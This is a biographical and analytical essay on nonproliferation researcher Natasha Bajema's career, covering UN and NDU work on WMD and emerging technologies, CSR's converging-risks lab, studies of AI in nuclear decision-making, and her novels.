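# Natasha Bajema's career: from weapons of mass destruction to artificial intelligence

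## Who is Natasha Bajema, and how was she trained?

Natasha E. Bajema is an American security researcher who studies nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and how new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), may change who can obtain them. She is a Senior Research Associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in Monterey, California, and co-edits the academic journal *Nonproliferation Review*. She previously worked on weapons policy for the US government for more than a decade, mostly at National Defense University (NDU), which teaches senior officers and officials, and then at the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), a security think tank in Washington.

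She came to AI from weapons policy rather than computer science, with graduate degrees in international policy and international relations. Her recent work listed in CNS's *Natasha Bajema Articles* includes a paper on generative AI for diplomats and policymakers and an interview with a chemist about AI and chemical weapons. Her background changes the opening question. An engineer usually starts with what a model can do, while a weapons specialist is more likely to start with the people who want a weapon, ask what still stops them, and only then ask whether a model removes that obstacle. The drawback is that she has to rely on others to judge how the models work.

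Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though the term is loose. Cameron (2000), writing in the journal that Bajema now co-edits, called defining it a "surprisingly difficult" question and limited it to weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Proliferation is the spread of such weapons to new states or groups, and nonproliferation covers the treaties, controls and policies meant to prevent it. The central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear arms and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A dual-use technology has legitimate civilian uses but can also serve a weapons programme. The standard example is uranium enrichment, which can supply a power station or a bomb.

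The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Natasha Bajema* (2021) gives the fullest account of her early posts. The foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, reposted this biography on its blog. CNS's staff biography confirms the government posts. Spark's *On a nuclear trail* (2022), a profile from Calvin University, where she took her first degree, dates her departure from government to 2019. *Natasha Bajema*, her author page on the defence news site Defense One, gives her earlier title at CSR.

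| Post | Institution | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior Political Officer, WMD Branch | UN Department for Disarmament Affairs | Not stated | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Research Associate | Center on International Cooperation, New York University | Not stated | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Senior Research Fellow; Director of the Program for Emerging Leaders | National Defense University | Left in 2019 | CNS; Lifeboat Foundation; Spark |
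| Special Advisor, on assignment from NDU | The Pentagon; National Nuclear Security Administration | Not stated | CNS; Lifeboat Foundation |
| Senior Fellow | Council on Strategic Risks | Not stated | Defense One |
| Director, Converging Risks Lab | Council on Strategic Risks | In post in May 2021 and March 2022 | Lifeboat Foundation; Spark |
| Senior Research Associate; co-editor, *Nonproliferation Review* | CNS | Current | CNS |

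The order of the first two rows is uncertain because the biography doesn't specify it. The 2019 date is consistent with the WMD Center's *Publications*, NDU's own list, where the entries under her name run from May 2017 to August 2019. She also founded and runs Nuclear Spin Cycle, a small consulting and publishing company.

### Calvin and Monterey

Bajema was in Calvin's class of 1998, and nothing about her time there suggested she would work on weapons of mass destruction. She told Spark that she had loved art in high school and picked up languages easily, and that a German professor, Jim Lamse, helped her get to Germany a few times to work and study.

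She then took an M.A. in international policy at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, now the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, where she became interested in WMD. In the university's profile, she says a professor "recognized something in me" and told her to make a career of the subject. On AllAuthor's *Natasha Bajema*, a page for readers of her novels, she jokes that at the local bar, a student of international politics in a town like Monterey runs "a significant risk of getting involved in WMD". The two accounts are compatible, and the joke probably has some basis, since CNS is in the same small town.

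Bajema also explains on her novelist's page why the subject held her. She had meant to study something more "normal", but these weapons combined danger, science and technology, geopolitics, and questions of war and peace. By this account, technology was part of the attraction from the beginning, though she wrote it long afterwards and for thriller readers.

### The United Nations and the High-Level Panel

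Bajema held a junior post in the WMD Branch of the Department for Disarmament Affairs, the part of the UN secretariat that deals with arms control. Her biographies list her title but not her duties. According to the Lifeboat Foundation page, she next worked at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, a research institute on multilateral security, where she supported the research staff of the High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change.

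Only that page names either job. AllAuthor's less specific mention of "a few short stints at the United Nations and a number of think tanks" is consistent with it. So are the New York University center's ties to the Panel. The Panel's chair thanked the center among the institutions that had given money or in-kind help, and in 2004 the center worked with local partners to organise regional consultations in Rio de Janeiro, Oslo, Singapore and Addis Ababa. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Bruce Jones was the Panel's deputy research director before he became the center's director. The Panel met from December 2003 to November 2004, so Bajema's post must fall in or close to that period.

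Bajema's name is not among the eleven on the Panel's published secretariat list, as one would expect of a research associate who supported the staff from a university. No passage of the final report can fairly be attributed to her. Still, the job placed her, early in her career, close to one of the broadest official reviews of WMD policy of that decade.

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had appointed the Panel at the end of a year that had "shaken the foundations of collective security", according to its terms of reference. Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, chaired the sixteen-member Panel, which included Brent Scowcroft, a former US national security adviser, Yevgeny Primakov, a former Russian prime minister, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had led both Norway and the World Health Organization. Annan asked them to examine present and future threats to peace, how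 those threats were connected, and what changes the UN would need. Their report, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), made 101 recommendations on subjects ranging from poverty to the make-up of the Security Council.

The members' immediate worry was that a state would run a secret nuclear weapons programme while belonging to the NPT, or would obey the letter of the treaty while collecting the materials and expertise it needed, then withdraw when it was ready. In the longer term, they feared that the treaty system would collapse. Almost 60 states were operating or building nuclear reactors, and at least 40 had the industry and science to make nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the legal and normative constraints disappeared. The Panel thought the erosion of the system could become irreversible and lead to "a cascade of proliferation".

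The Panel could take some reassurance from history. In 1963, when four states had nuclear arsenals, the US government expected another 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states within a decade. By 2004 the known total was eight. The Panel gave much of the credit to the NPT and the IAEA, which in its view had strengthened a norm against the weapons, given states supervised access to civilian nuclear technology, and reassured them about what their neighbours were doing. These explanations are plausible, but the failed forecast is weak evidence for them. The forecast may have been bad, and security guarantees from allies probably kept some countries from building a bomb. The cascade that the Panel itself predicted also didn't happen in the two decades after 2004, although North Korea joined the list.

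The Panel's members treated terrorism as a separate nuclear danger, one that would exist even if no further state built a bomb. Their main concern was loose material. Research reactors in 27 countries held 1,300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, many storage sites had poor security, and investigators had documented more than 200 incidents of trafficking in nuclear materials over the previous decade. The Panel worried less about radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. It called them weapons of mass disruption, more likely to cause panic and expensive evacuations than mass death, and recommended telling the public so in advance. Cameron's narrow definition would exclude most of them from the WMD category.

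The complaint about chemical weapons was that they were being destroyed too slowly. Inspectors had verified the destruction of only 9,600 of the 70,000 metric tons of declared agents, and at that pace the work would continue past even the extended deadline of 2012.

The paragraph on biology comes closest to the subject of Bajema's later career. The Panel wrote that advances in biotechnology promise cures for diseases but also "increase opportunities for the development of deadly new ones". Countless medical and research facilities already had equipment that could serve either purpose. This is the dual-use problem, because banning the equipment would also mean losing the medicine. The Panel estimated that a smallpox attack could kill between 100,000 and a million people, but it used what it called worst-case assumptions, so the figures are better read as an upper bound than as a forecast.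 In his foreword, Annan wrote of "both the promise and the peril" of biotechnology. Thirteen years later Bajema's centre at NDU published *Peril and Promise*, a study of emerging technologies and WMD that it lists under her name. The phrase is a common one, so the similarity may be accidental.

As a remedy, the Panel proposed four layers of action. The outermost would reduce demand for the weapons, and *UN High-Level Panel Report* (Dutto, 2004), a summary for the Carnegie Endowment, put that layer in its headline. Nuclear-armed states were to honour their disarmament commitments, reaffirm their pledges not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, and reduce the risk of accidental war, where appropriate by taking weapons off high alert. The members said bluntly that "lacklustre disarmament" by the nuclear powers weakened the whole system's authority over everyone else. They also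 wanted governments to return to talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, this time with the biotechnology industry taking part.

The next layer aimed to limit the supply of materials and expertise. The Panel wanted incentives for states to forgo their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a voluntary, time-limited halt to building new ones. The layer after that was enforcement by the Security Council, and the last was public health and civil defence, in case everything else failed. Much of this depended on the IAEA's inspectors, and the IAEA reported that the Panel had called the agency "an extraordinary bargain".

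### The doctorate

Bajema earned her doctorate in international relations at Tufts University's Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy. Midway through the programme she took the job at NDU, knowing, as she told Spark, that combining the two would not be easy. She finished the doctorate while working there as an analyst. Neither her CNS biography nor any other published one gives the title, year or argument of her dissertation.

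### Two McGraw-Hill volumes

The Lifeboat Foundation biography credits her with co-editing two McGraw-Hill books, *Terrorism and Counterterrorism* and *Weapons of Mass Destruction and Terrorism*. She did co-edit the first, but the biography appears to overstate her role in the second.

*Weapons of Mass Destruction and Terrorism* (Howard and Forest, 2007) came out in April 2007. The publisher's description names only two editors: Russell Howard, a retired brigadier general who was the founding director of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, and James Forest, a terrorism scholar. West Point's notice and a library record that dates the book to 2008 (Howard and Forest, 2008) also name only these two, as does the 2012 second edition. Judging by the table of contents, Bajema contributed as an author. In her original essay, "Assessing the Role of the Nonproliferation Regimes", she asks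 whether the treaties and the bodies that police them are of any use against terrorists who want WMD.

It is a good question, and an awkward one for her field, because nonproliferation treaties bind governments but not terrorist groups. If the threat has moved from states to small groups, a system of declarations and inspections may be aimed at the wrong actors. A defender of the treaties could reply that a small group is unlikely to produce its own enriched uranium. It would have to steal or buy it from a stock that some state controls, and the treaties cover those stocks. That reply is strong for nuclear weapons but much weaker for biological ones, because ordinary laboratories have the raw materials and the skilled people needed to make them.

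The rest of the volume, more than 600 pages of new essays and reprinted articles for university courses, runs from definitions through the types of weapon to responses and future threats. Howard and Forest included doubters, and one chapter, "The WMD Terrorism Hype", has an article in which the political scientist Andrew O'Neil asks how serious the threat is. Bajema's essay is the only piece in the chapter on nonproliferation regimes, which comes between a chapter on deterrence and pre-emption and one on interdiction and law enforcement. Near the end, Forrest Waller and Michael George contribute an essay on emerging WMD technologies, the subject in which Bajema later specialized.

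Howard and Sawyer (2004) edited the previous version of *Terrorism and Counterterrorism*, the older title, without Bajema. She joined them for the third edition, which a library record lists as Bajema, Howard and colleagues (2009) and which grew from 544 to 674 pages. The first part collects writing on the philosophical, political and religious roots of terrorism and on its methods, from suicide bombing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with "genomic terrorism" among the newer threats. The second part covers military and other responses, and the ethical arguments over using force outside a declared war. New chapters discuss the media, the private sector and what winning a war on terrorism might mean. West Point's notice advertises the editors' "practical field experience in the nation's war on terrorism". That description fits Howard, a Special Forces veteran, and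 perhaps Sawyer, then an Army major, better than it fits Bajema, whose biographies record only office and academic work up to then.

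## What did she do at National Defense University?

Bajema joined National Defense University in October 2008, midway through her doctorate, and stayed for more than ten years. She worked in its Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, which does research and teaching primarily for the Defense Department but also for the rest of the US government. Robert Joseph founded the center in 1994 with the backing of Ash Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense. According to the university's *The World's Most Destructive Weapons* (2024), a history by the center's own staff, the need for it had become clear during the 1991 Gulf War, when the Pentagon had to deter Iraqi chemical and perhaps biological attacks but was short of good detectors, protective supplies and intelligence.

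The center's staff teach officers and officials, write research papers and host discussions in which nobody may quote a speaker by name without permission. The staff grew from three at the start to about 20 by 2015. The center had no budget line and relied on outside sponsors, mostly Pentagon offices whose job is to counter WMD. One of those offices provided most of the money for the technology study that Bajema later led. Such an office has some interest in hearing that the threat is growing, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though the study also included findings its sponsors may not have wanted to hear.

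Bajema was a Senior Research Fellow, but she spent much of 2010 to 2013 on loan to other agencies. The author note in her *WMD in the Digital Age* (2018) lists assignments in the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs and at the National Nuclear Security Administration, but doesn't specify her roles beyond "in various capacities". The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. She worked in its nonproliferation office, which helps keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands. Back at NDU, she researched threat reduction, the programs through which the United States helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. She also taught an elective on WMD through film.

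She also directed the Program for Emerging Leaders, a course the center started in 2008, the year she arrived. According to National Defense University's *Program for Emerging Leaders*, it chose mid-career people from across the government by competition and taught them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about the agencies and procedures for dealing with them. Applicants were mid-grade civilians or military officers at about the rank of captain or major, and they didn't need any background in WMD. The U.S. Navy's *Program for Emerging Leaders (PEL)* (2014), a call for applicants issued while Bajema was at the center, lists the same grades and ranks.

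A class began with a summer course, which in 2016 ran for five days in June, according to National Defense University's *PEL Summer Immersion* (2016). Members had to attend 90 hours of sessions. They also met senior officials and visited places such as the White House, CIA headquarters and the national laboratories. Part of the purpose was to build contacts, since an official would handle a WMD crisis better if he or she already knew whom to phone in another department.

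The Lifeboat Foundation biography doesn't give dates for Bajema's time as director, but Amanda Moodie was director by the time of National Defense University's *2020 Application Package*. Starting in fiscal year 2023, the Pentagon stopped paying for new classes. Teaching capable people who knew nothing about the subject may have shaped how Bajema writes. Her NDU papers explain WMD through smartphones and hobby drones, and readers can follow them without technical training.

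### Five technologies and one workshop

Bajema turned to technology as principal investigator of *Emergence and Convergence*, a multi-year study of how new technologies might change the WMD threat. Its first product was *Peril and Promise* (Bajema and DiEuliis, 2017), a report on a workshop held on 13–14 October 2016, where about 100 people from government, universities, industry and nonprofits discussed five groups of technologies. *Peril and Promise* summarizes the panels and adds research by Bajema and Diane DiEuliis, a colleague at the center who chaired the biotechnology panel.

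Their conclusions were less alarming than the title suggests. 3D printing, which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, was still "mostly in the theoretical realm" as a route to WMD, because no state or group had used it to develop a new weapon. The clearest user was the United States, where a Kansas City plant that makes non-nuclear parts for American warheads had saved $10 million in development costs by making prototypes on 30 desktop printers. The authors expected nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, to bring more help for defenders than new danger in the near term. The equipment was expensive and the training long, which kept weaker states and small groups out.

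Robotics worried them more. They concluded that drones gave non-state groups a ready means of delivery, while robots gave advanced militaries a way to work in contaminated places without risking people. They could point to several drone incidents. In 2013 a protester flew a drone to within feet of Angela Merkel, the German chancellor. In 2015 a man landed one carrying radioactive material on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. In the month of the workshop, the Islamic State group (ISIS) killed two soldiers with a drone full of explosives.

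Bajema and DiEuliis gave their most mixed assessment to synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones. They expected it to bring great benefits for health and the economy but also to worsen the dual-use problem, and they expected the science to keep advancing faster than policy. They also wrote that progress in biotechnology alone would not overcome the difficulty of turning an organism into a weapon and spreading it, a point that later papers gave less attention than it deserves.

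Nuclear technology served mainly as a comparison. It is old, it has few legitimate users, and governments can identify nearly all of them. Yet when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a laser enrichment plant in 2012, the risk of proliferation played no part in the decision. If regulators can overlook proliferation in the easiest case, they are unlikely to do better with tools that millions of people use for good reasons. Bajema and DiEuliis concluded that any attempt to control the new technologies the way governments control nuclear technology was "destined for failure", and that fears about WMD should not drive American technology policy as a whole. This was a fairly brave conclusion for a WMD center with WMD sponsors to publish. Bajema and DiEuliis had no alternative to offer yet, but promised a menu of options at the end of the study.

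The report also previewed a survey using the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until, ideally, they approach a consensus. The center invited about 3,500 experts and received 120 completed responses in the first round, a little over 3 per cent. The report acknowledged that such a survey isn't meant to be statistically representative. The low response rate is still a problem, because people who think a technology is dangerous may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about its dangers. Bajema surveyed experts again in 2025, this time on AI.

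### Biology as data

The study's series of research papers began in April 2018. Kenneth Turner, who had administered the survey as an intern, wrote the first, on commercial drones. National Defense University also lists one by Bajema from that month, on the barriers between soldiers and innovators in the Pentagon's system for buying equipment. The third paper, *The Digitization of Biology* (Bajema, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018), came out in July and examined what happens to security when living things become information. The other two authors were Charles Lutes, the center's director, and Yong-Bee Lim.

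DNA stores its instructions as a long string of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A sequencing machine reads a sample and saves the order of the letters as a computer file. A synthesis machine does the reverse, making physical DNA from the file. Scientists with access to both can study or remake a gene without receiving a sample. *Biodata Risks and Synthetic Biology* (DiEuliis, Lutes and Giordano, 2018) uses "biodata" to mean the genetic code together with the information attached to it, such as which proteins a gene produces and what they do.

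In 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter's team put a synthetic genome into a bacterial cell, and the cell grew and multiplied. By 2018 a Canadian group had also rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The group said its aim was a better vaccine. Bajema's October paper cites the July paper for both cases. They are good evidence that a digital file can replace a physical sample, but weaker evidence about what terrorists could do, since professional scientists did the work in both.

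The gaps in governance arise because controls on physical samples, such as locked freezers and customs checks, do little about a genetic sequence in an open online database. In 2018 the best remaining checkpoint was at the specialist firms that supplied most researchers with DNA, since they could screen orders for signs of bad intent. Bajema pointed out that a new method of synthesis might lead to benchtop machines, which would let researchers make DNA without going through those firms.

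She also worried about who holds the data. Companies that engineer microbes keep valuable sequences and algorithms on networks that hackers can enter. She wrote that by 2016 China owned more than half the world's sequencing capacity, some of it inside American companies, "presumably" with access to Americans' genomes. She inferred that access from ownership and documented no transfer. Bajema and Langer later wrote about privacy law in a magazine article, *Murder He Wrote*. They explain that US law protects genetic information in a medical record, but not information from saliva that a customer mails to an ancestry company. In 2018 one of these companies, 23andMe, sold a drug maker the exclusive right to mine five million profiles for $300 million.

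### A stadium, and three trends

*WMD in the Digital Age*, from October 2018, is the most ambitious of the three publications. Bajema opens it with an invented news story in which terrorists attack a sports stadium with a biological weapon. They bought drones from an online shop, coordinated them with free software, and made a virus from genetic information they found on the internet. None of the terrorists were near the stadium, and the police have no leads.

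She uses the story to introduce three trends. Digitization is the conversion and movement of information between the physical and digital worlds. In the story, both the virus and the program that flies the drones begin as files. Convergence is the combining of separate technologies or fields of research, although Bajema concedes that experts don't agree on a definition. She gives the example of phone makers, who needed tiny, cheap motion sensors and satellite receivers and bought so many that the same parts made affordable drones possible. An analyst watching only weapons laboratories would have missed this development. Democratization is the shift of capability from governments and large companies to small firms, hobbyists and individuals, which is why the terrorists in her story need neither a state sponsor nor much money.

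The trends reinforce one another. Digital files are easy to copy, so tools spread, and a large market for one product lowers the price of parts for the next. Bajema argues that together the trends lower the barriers to WMD and weaken the controls that governments have built since the Cold War.

Her argument about barriers relies largely on what she calls embedded expertise. A machinist once needed years of practice to make a precise part. Now an engineer can put much of that skill into a design file, and someone without the skill can make the part with a suitable printer and the right material. Automated laboratory machines and instructional videos do something similar for biology. She adds that digital copies cost almost nothing, so an underpaid weapons scientist might be tempted to sell designs anonymously.

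Her main example is A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge designs from his Dutch employer in 1975 and later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network began to unravel in 2003, when intelligence agencies tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts to a ship bound for Libya. Bajema asks the reader to imagine Khan with 3D printers, emailing designs to small workshops and shipping far less. The exercise is useful for planners, but it doesn't show that the method would work. Her real example is evidence against it, since ISIS had money and territory but bought its drone parts through a network of as many as five businesses in three countries instead of printing them.

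Another historical example has a similar weakness. Bajema notes that news of nuclear fission took weeks to spread in the winter of 1938–39 and would take less than a day now. But the first atomic bomb came six and a half years later. Making the material was the slow part, and faster news would have saved only a few weeks.

Her argument about controls is stronger. In 2013 an American group put the design for a plastic gun online, and people downloaded it about 100,000 times before the State Department ordered its removal. Copies soon appeared on foreign websites, and some enthusiasts moved to encrypted channels, where officials could see even less. The Proliferation Security Initiative, under which more than 100 countries agree to intercept WMD cargoes, was designed for ships and containers and cannot stop an email. US regulators required drone owners to register for five dollars, but anyone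 planning an attack could ignore the rule. Bajema's general point is that rules that once had to bind states and manufacturers now have to bind individuals, whom treaties reach poorly.

That seems right for guns and drones, but less so for WMD. A nuclear weapon still needs fissile material, which *Peril and Promise* had called the primary barrier and which a digital file can't supply. In biology, the firms that screen DNA orders could also intervene, so in 2018 the intervention point had not moved all the way from the state to the individual, even if her worry about bench-top machines was reasonable.

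### Practical skill, and the small part for AI

The strongest objection at the time concerned tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, had raised it in a 2011 essay on terrorism and synthetic biology. Bajema quotes him as saying that this knowledge comes from working under an expert or from long trial and error, and that it fades without practice. Tucker also warned that many standard genetic parts behave differently from one cell type or laboratory to another, so a catalogue of parts doesn't guarantee a working organism. He cited Venter, who said that highly skilled biologists had needed "a lengthy process of trial and error" at each stage of the 2010 experiment.

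Bajema took this seriously, and her study borrowed Tucker's framework for judging which technologies are easy to misuse and hard to govern. She accepts that tacit knowledge remains an important barrier, that technology erodes it unevenly, and that getting from synthetic DNA to a viable virus takes further expertise. She admits that there were "few direct links" so far between the new technologies and WMD. But she argues that the barrier was weakening, because machines were getting easier to use and one video journal had already published more than 8,000 demonstrations of laboratory work, some showing techniques that writing can't convey.

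That's a fair reply, but it doesn't justify the opening scene. Right after the stadium story, Bajema writes that the potential for non-state actors to carry out such an attack "already exists today". Her own later pages make that hard to believe. The story takes only a sentence or two to get its terrorists through the stages that she and Tucker both describe as difficult, and the paper gives no case of a small group managing them. It also reports no results from the expert survey, which might have shown how many specialists agreed with her. I read the scenario as a warning about where several trends could lead, and the claim that the potential already existed in 2018 as an overstatement.

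AI has only a small part in this work. In 2016 it wasn't one of the five technology groups, and it appeared mostly as software that would let drones navigate and swarm without a pilot. In 2018 Bajema called it the next major breakthrough in the use of digital information, meaning machine learning that finds patterns in large data sets and forecasts trends. She would now call this predictive AI, a model trained on selected data for a defined task. She lists design files, automated machines and videos as carriers of expertise, but doesn't consider a program that could answer a novice's questions or help work out why an experiment had failed. Few people in weapons policy were considering such a program in 2018. Both her idea of embedded expertise and Tucker's objection to it would fit one well.

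Her recommendations were modest compared with the problem she described. She wanted the government to bring cyber specialists into its work on WMD, spend more on forecasting, and try partnering with the companies that now led research. She wrote that extending the old controls to the new technologies would fail and harm American industry. In January 2019 the center held a symposium on the digitization of WMD, where DiEuliis hosted the discussion on biology. Hurt (2019) covered the symposium for a biodefense newsletter in *Review of the "Digitization of WMD" Symposium*.

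## What did she do at the Council on Strategic Risks, and why does she write fiction?

After National Defense University, Bajema moved to the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR). CSR had three parts: the Center for Climate and Security, the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, and the Converging Risks Lab, where specialists from different fields worked on problems that no single field covered.

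Her biographies don't say when she became a Senior Fellow or took over the lab. She was its director by March 2021, when Christine Cavallo interviewed her and several colleagues for *This Month, Meet the CSR Women Making History*. She still held the post on 23 May 2022, when she co-hosted an episode of the Council on Strategic Risks podcast *On the Verge*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Caroline Baxter* says that Baxter, a later director, came to the lab after leaving the Pentagon in 2024 and leads its work on AI and national security.

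### How one danger feeds another

Converging risks are dangers from different fields that make one another worse. The lab's longest-running example combines climate change, nuclear energy and nuclear security. A government that wants electricity without carbon emissions may build reactors. The Center for Climate and Security's *Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs* (2017) pointed to Nigeria, Jordan, Bangladesh, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which were pursuing nuclear energy while coping with climate, economic and security problems at home. With more reactors, more people handle nuclear material and technology, and a state or terrorist group could divert some of it to a weapon. The Center for Climate and Security (2017) reported that even Daniel Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary who wants more nuclear power to slow climate change, acknowledged that danger.

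Most reactors need a lot of cooling water, so they stand beside rivers or the sea. The Center for Climate and Security (2024) lists drought, rising seas and extreme rainfall among the hazards they face as the climate changes. The cover of *Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs* (Parthemore and Nolan, 2017) has a photograph of one case, the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska during the Missouri River flood of June 2011. Political instability can be just as dangerous to a plant. In 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, and forced its staff to keep the reactors running, as Parthemore and Andrea Rezzonico wrote for the Center for Climate and Security.

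These cases show that floods and wars can reach nuclear plants. They provide little evidence about whether a warmer climate makes nuclear war more likely, a question the lab raised in a video series in October 2020. So many political choices lie between a failed harvest and a nuclear strike that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of one leading to the other. Abandoning nuclear energy wouldn't remove the problem, either. CSR's working group concluded in the Center for Climate and Security's *Connecting Nuclear and Climate Policy in the Biden Administration* (2020) that either expanding nuclear power or abandoning it would profoundly affect safety, security and nonproliferation. One likely reason is that a country that stops selling reactors also loses influence over how its former customers handle their fuel.

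Bajema inherited most of this argument, since the climate and nuclear project ran from 2017 to 2020. Under her, the lab began a follow-up in 2022 on how the United States could regain its lead in nuclear energy and make the industry safer. She and Rezzonico, her deputy, interviewed Poneman for the podcast that May. Poneman knew the subject well but was not neutral, because he ran Centrus Energy, which sells reactor fuel, and sat on CSR's board.

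CNS also credits her with leading work on the long-term effects of using nuclear weapons. According to a staff notice from the Center for Climate and Security, CSR hired Lily Boland, a foresight specialist, to lead the analysis, and Yong-Bee Lim, one of Bajema's co-authors on *The Digitization of Biology*, became the lab's deputy director. Nuclear war can also affect the climate, and Bajema has written a pilot screenplay for a television series on that subject.

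She also moderated podcast discussions of illegal logging and wildlife crime, which shows how broad the idea of converging risks can be. Almost any two problems affect each other in some way, so calling them converging risks is useful mainly when the link changes what somebody should do, as it does for an engineer choosing the height of a reactor's flood wall.

### Nuclear decisions and several technologies at once

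The project that matters most for AI began in 2020, when the European Leadership Network, a group of former senior officials and security specialists, set out to study how new technologies might affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier research had mostly examined the technologies one at a time, but the network was concerned with what happens when many of them change together, as it explains in *Nuclear and New Technologies*. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reviewed 75 English-language publications. The network held workshops with the Oracle Partnership, a forecasting firm. The Arms Control Association worked on remedies, and CSR's job was to develop methods to help decision-makers cope with several technologies at once.

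CNS says that Bajema led CSR's work on this subject. CSR could also draw on Rear Admiral John Gower. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *John Gower*, he was an adviser to CSR's Nolan Center and had led on nuclear weapons policy at the British defence ministry. The findings described here come from CSR's partners and other institutes, so they are better evidence of the debate Bajema had joined than of her own conclusions.

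A decision about nuclear use usually starts with a warning. Satellites or radars detect something, and officers must judge whether it is an attack, a fault or a trick. AI can sort sensor data faster than people can, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) lists better warning among its benefits. But an attacker could mislead the software by corrupting the data it receives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, describes a further "liar's dividend" for the attacker. Once officers know that some of their data may be false, they may doubt the true data as well. They could then freeze, or escalate by mistake.

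Next, somebody has to tell the leader what the warning means and what the options are. In the Institute for Security and Technology's tabletop exercise, a crisis game, players had more confidence in human sources of advice than in machines, despite a common fear that leaders will trust a machine too much at this point. The institute wanted more research on the size of the gap. The game took place before most officials had much experience with chatbots, so people might behave differently now. Distrust can also do harm, because sometimes the machine will be right when the general is wrong. In a February 2026 report for the European Leadership Network, Ganna Pogrebna and Rishi Paul found that human judgment and AI systems can interact in ways that reinforce risk. For example, an officer who already expects an attack may accept a false alarm because it agrees with him.

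Then the leader must decide, perhaps within minutes. The European Leadership Network groups technologies by their effects, and one group speeds up conflict. It includes hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons, robot swarms and cyber operations that use AI. AI might also give a leader more time to decide. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command was bringing AI into nuclear command and control to "accelerate human decision-making", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025).

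That helps only if the leader gets to use the minutes saved. If analysis takes two minutes instead of six and the deadline stays the same, the leader has four more minutes to think. If the other side's forces speed up too, or everyone comes to expect a faster answer, the gain disappears and the case for letting a machine decide gets stronger. The European Leadership Network (2021) already saw "a greater move towards autonomous decisions" when it reported on a workshop that year.

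The project's distinctive claim is that these problems make one another worse, which a study of only missiles or only deepfakes would miss. Suppose a hypersonic missile leaves a president ten minutes to respond, a cyberattack has put one radar's data in doubt, and a fake video shows the rival leader ordering an attack. Officials could probably handle any one of these alone, but checking the radar and the video takes time, and the missile leaves almost none.

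The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly expert opinion. The network put 20 former practitioners, including NATO secretaries general and military chiefs, through a worst-case scenario. It reported that the exercise confirmed its assumptions that the mix of technologies would add uncertainty and shorten the time for decisions. Since the scenario was a worst case, their agreement isn't a strong test. Their comments about people like themselves are more informative. They thought decision-makers didn't understand the technologies well enough, and they strongly wanted to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the decision. That is a sensible minimum, but it protects less than it seems to if the person has three minutes and sees only what the software has selected.

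For technologies that shorten decision time, the network recommends traditional arms control, a promise not to be the first to use strategic cyber weapons, and national systems for tracking activity in space. For communications, it recommends that engineers build in security from the start. It treats directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, separately because they might blunt a nuclear attack. A rival who fears that its missiles will no longer get through may respond by building more of them.

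In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, Paul later set out guardrails and a self-assessment that governments can adopt on their own. This is practical when few arms control treaties are left, but a government may grade itself leniently. The cyber promise has a similar weakness, because inspectors can't count hidden code the way they can count missile silos.

Bajema discussed the problem of false data in a podcast on 9 May 2022 that built on the joint project. She and her guest, David Maher, a former chief scientist of AT&T's secure communications business, talked about how to establish where data came from and whether blockchain, a shared record whose past entries are very hard to change, could help. A blockchain could show that a satellite image is the same file that the operator recorded an hour earlier, but not that the image showed a real missile or that the operator was honest.

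Her Defense One article, "How to Counter China's Coronavirus Disinformation Campaign", also dealt with disinformation. It argued that Beijing was using lies to undermine America's standing and that the United States should answer with science and truth. A pandemic lasts for months, so scientists have time to check a claim and publish a correction, but a president facing a missile warning doesn't. Maher's subject, authenticating data before anyone needs them, is therefore more relevant to nuclear decisions than rebuttal afterwards.

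### The novels

While working at CSR, Bajema also ran her company, Nuclear Spin Cycle. Its work includes *Radioactive Road Trippin'*, a travel show meant to teach the public about nuclear risks. By May 2021, the Lifeboat Foundation listed four novels by her: *Bionic Bug*, *Project Gecko*, *Genomic Data* and *Rescind Order*.

She treats her novels as part of her work. "I approach writing fiction and nonfiction in the same way", she told Cavallo in 2021, although the audience, style and content differ. She said she writes mainly to inform and provoke thought, and hopes it will lead to constructive action. On her Audible author page, she says a fascination with new technology led her to write the series about her heroine, Lara Kingsley.

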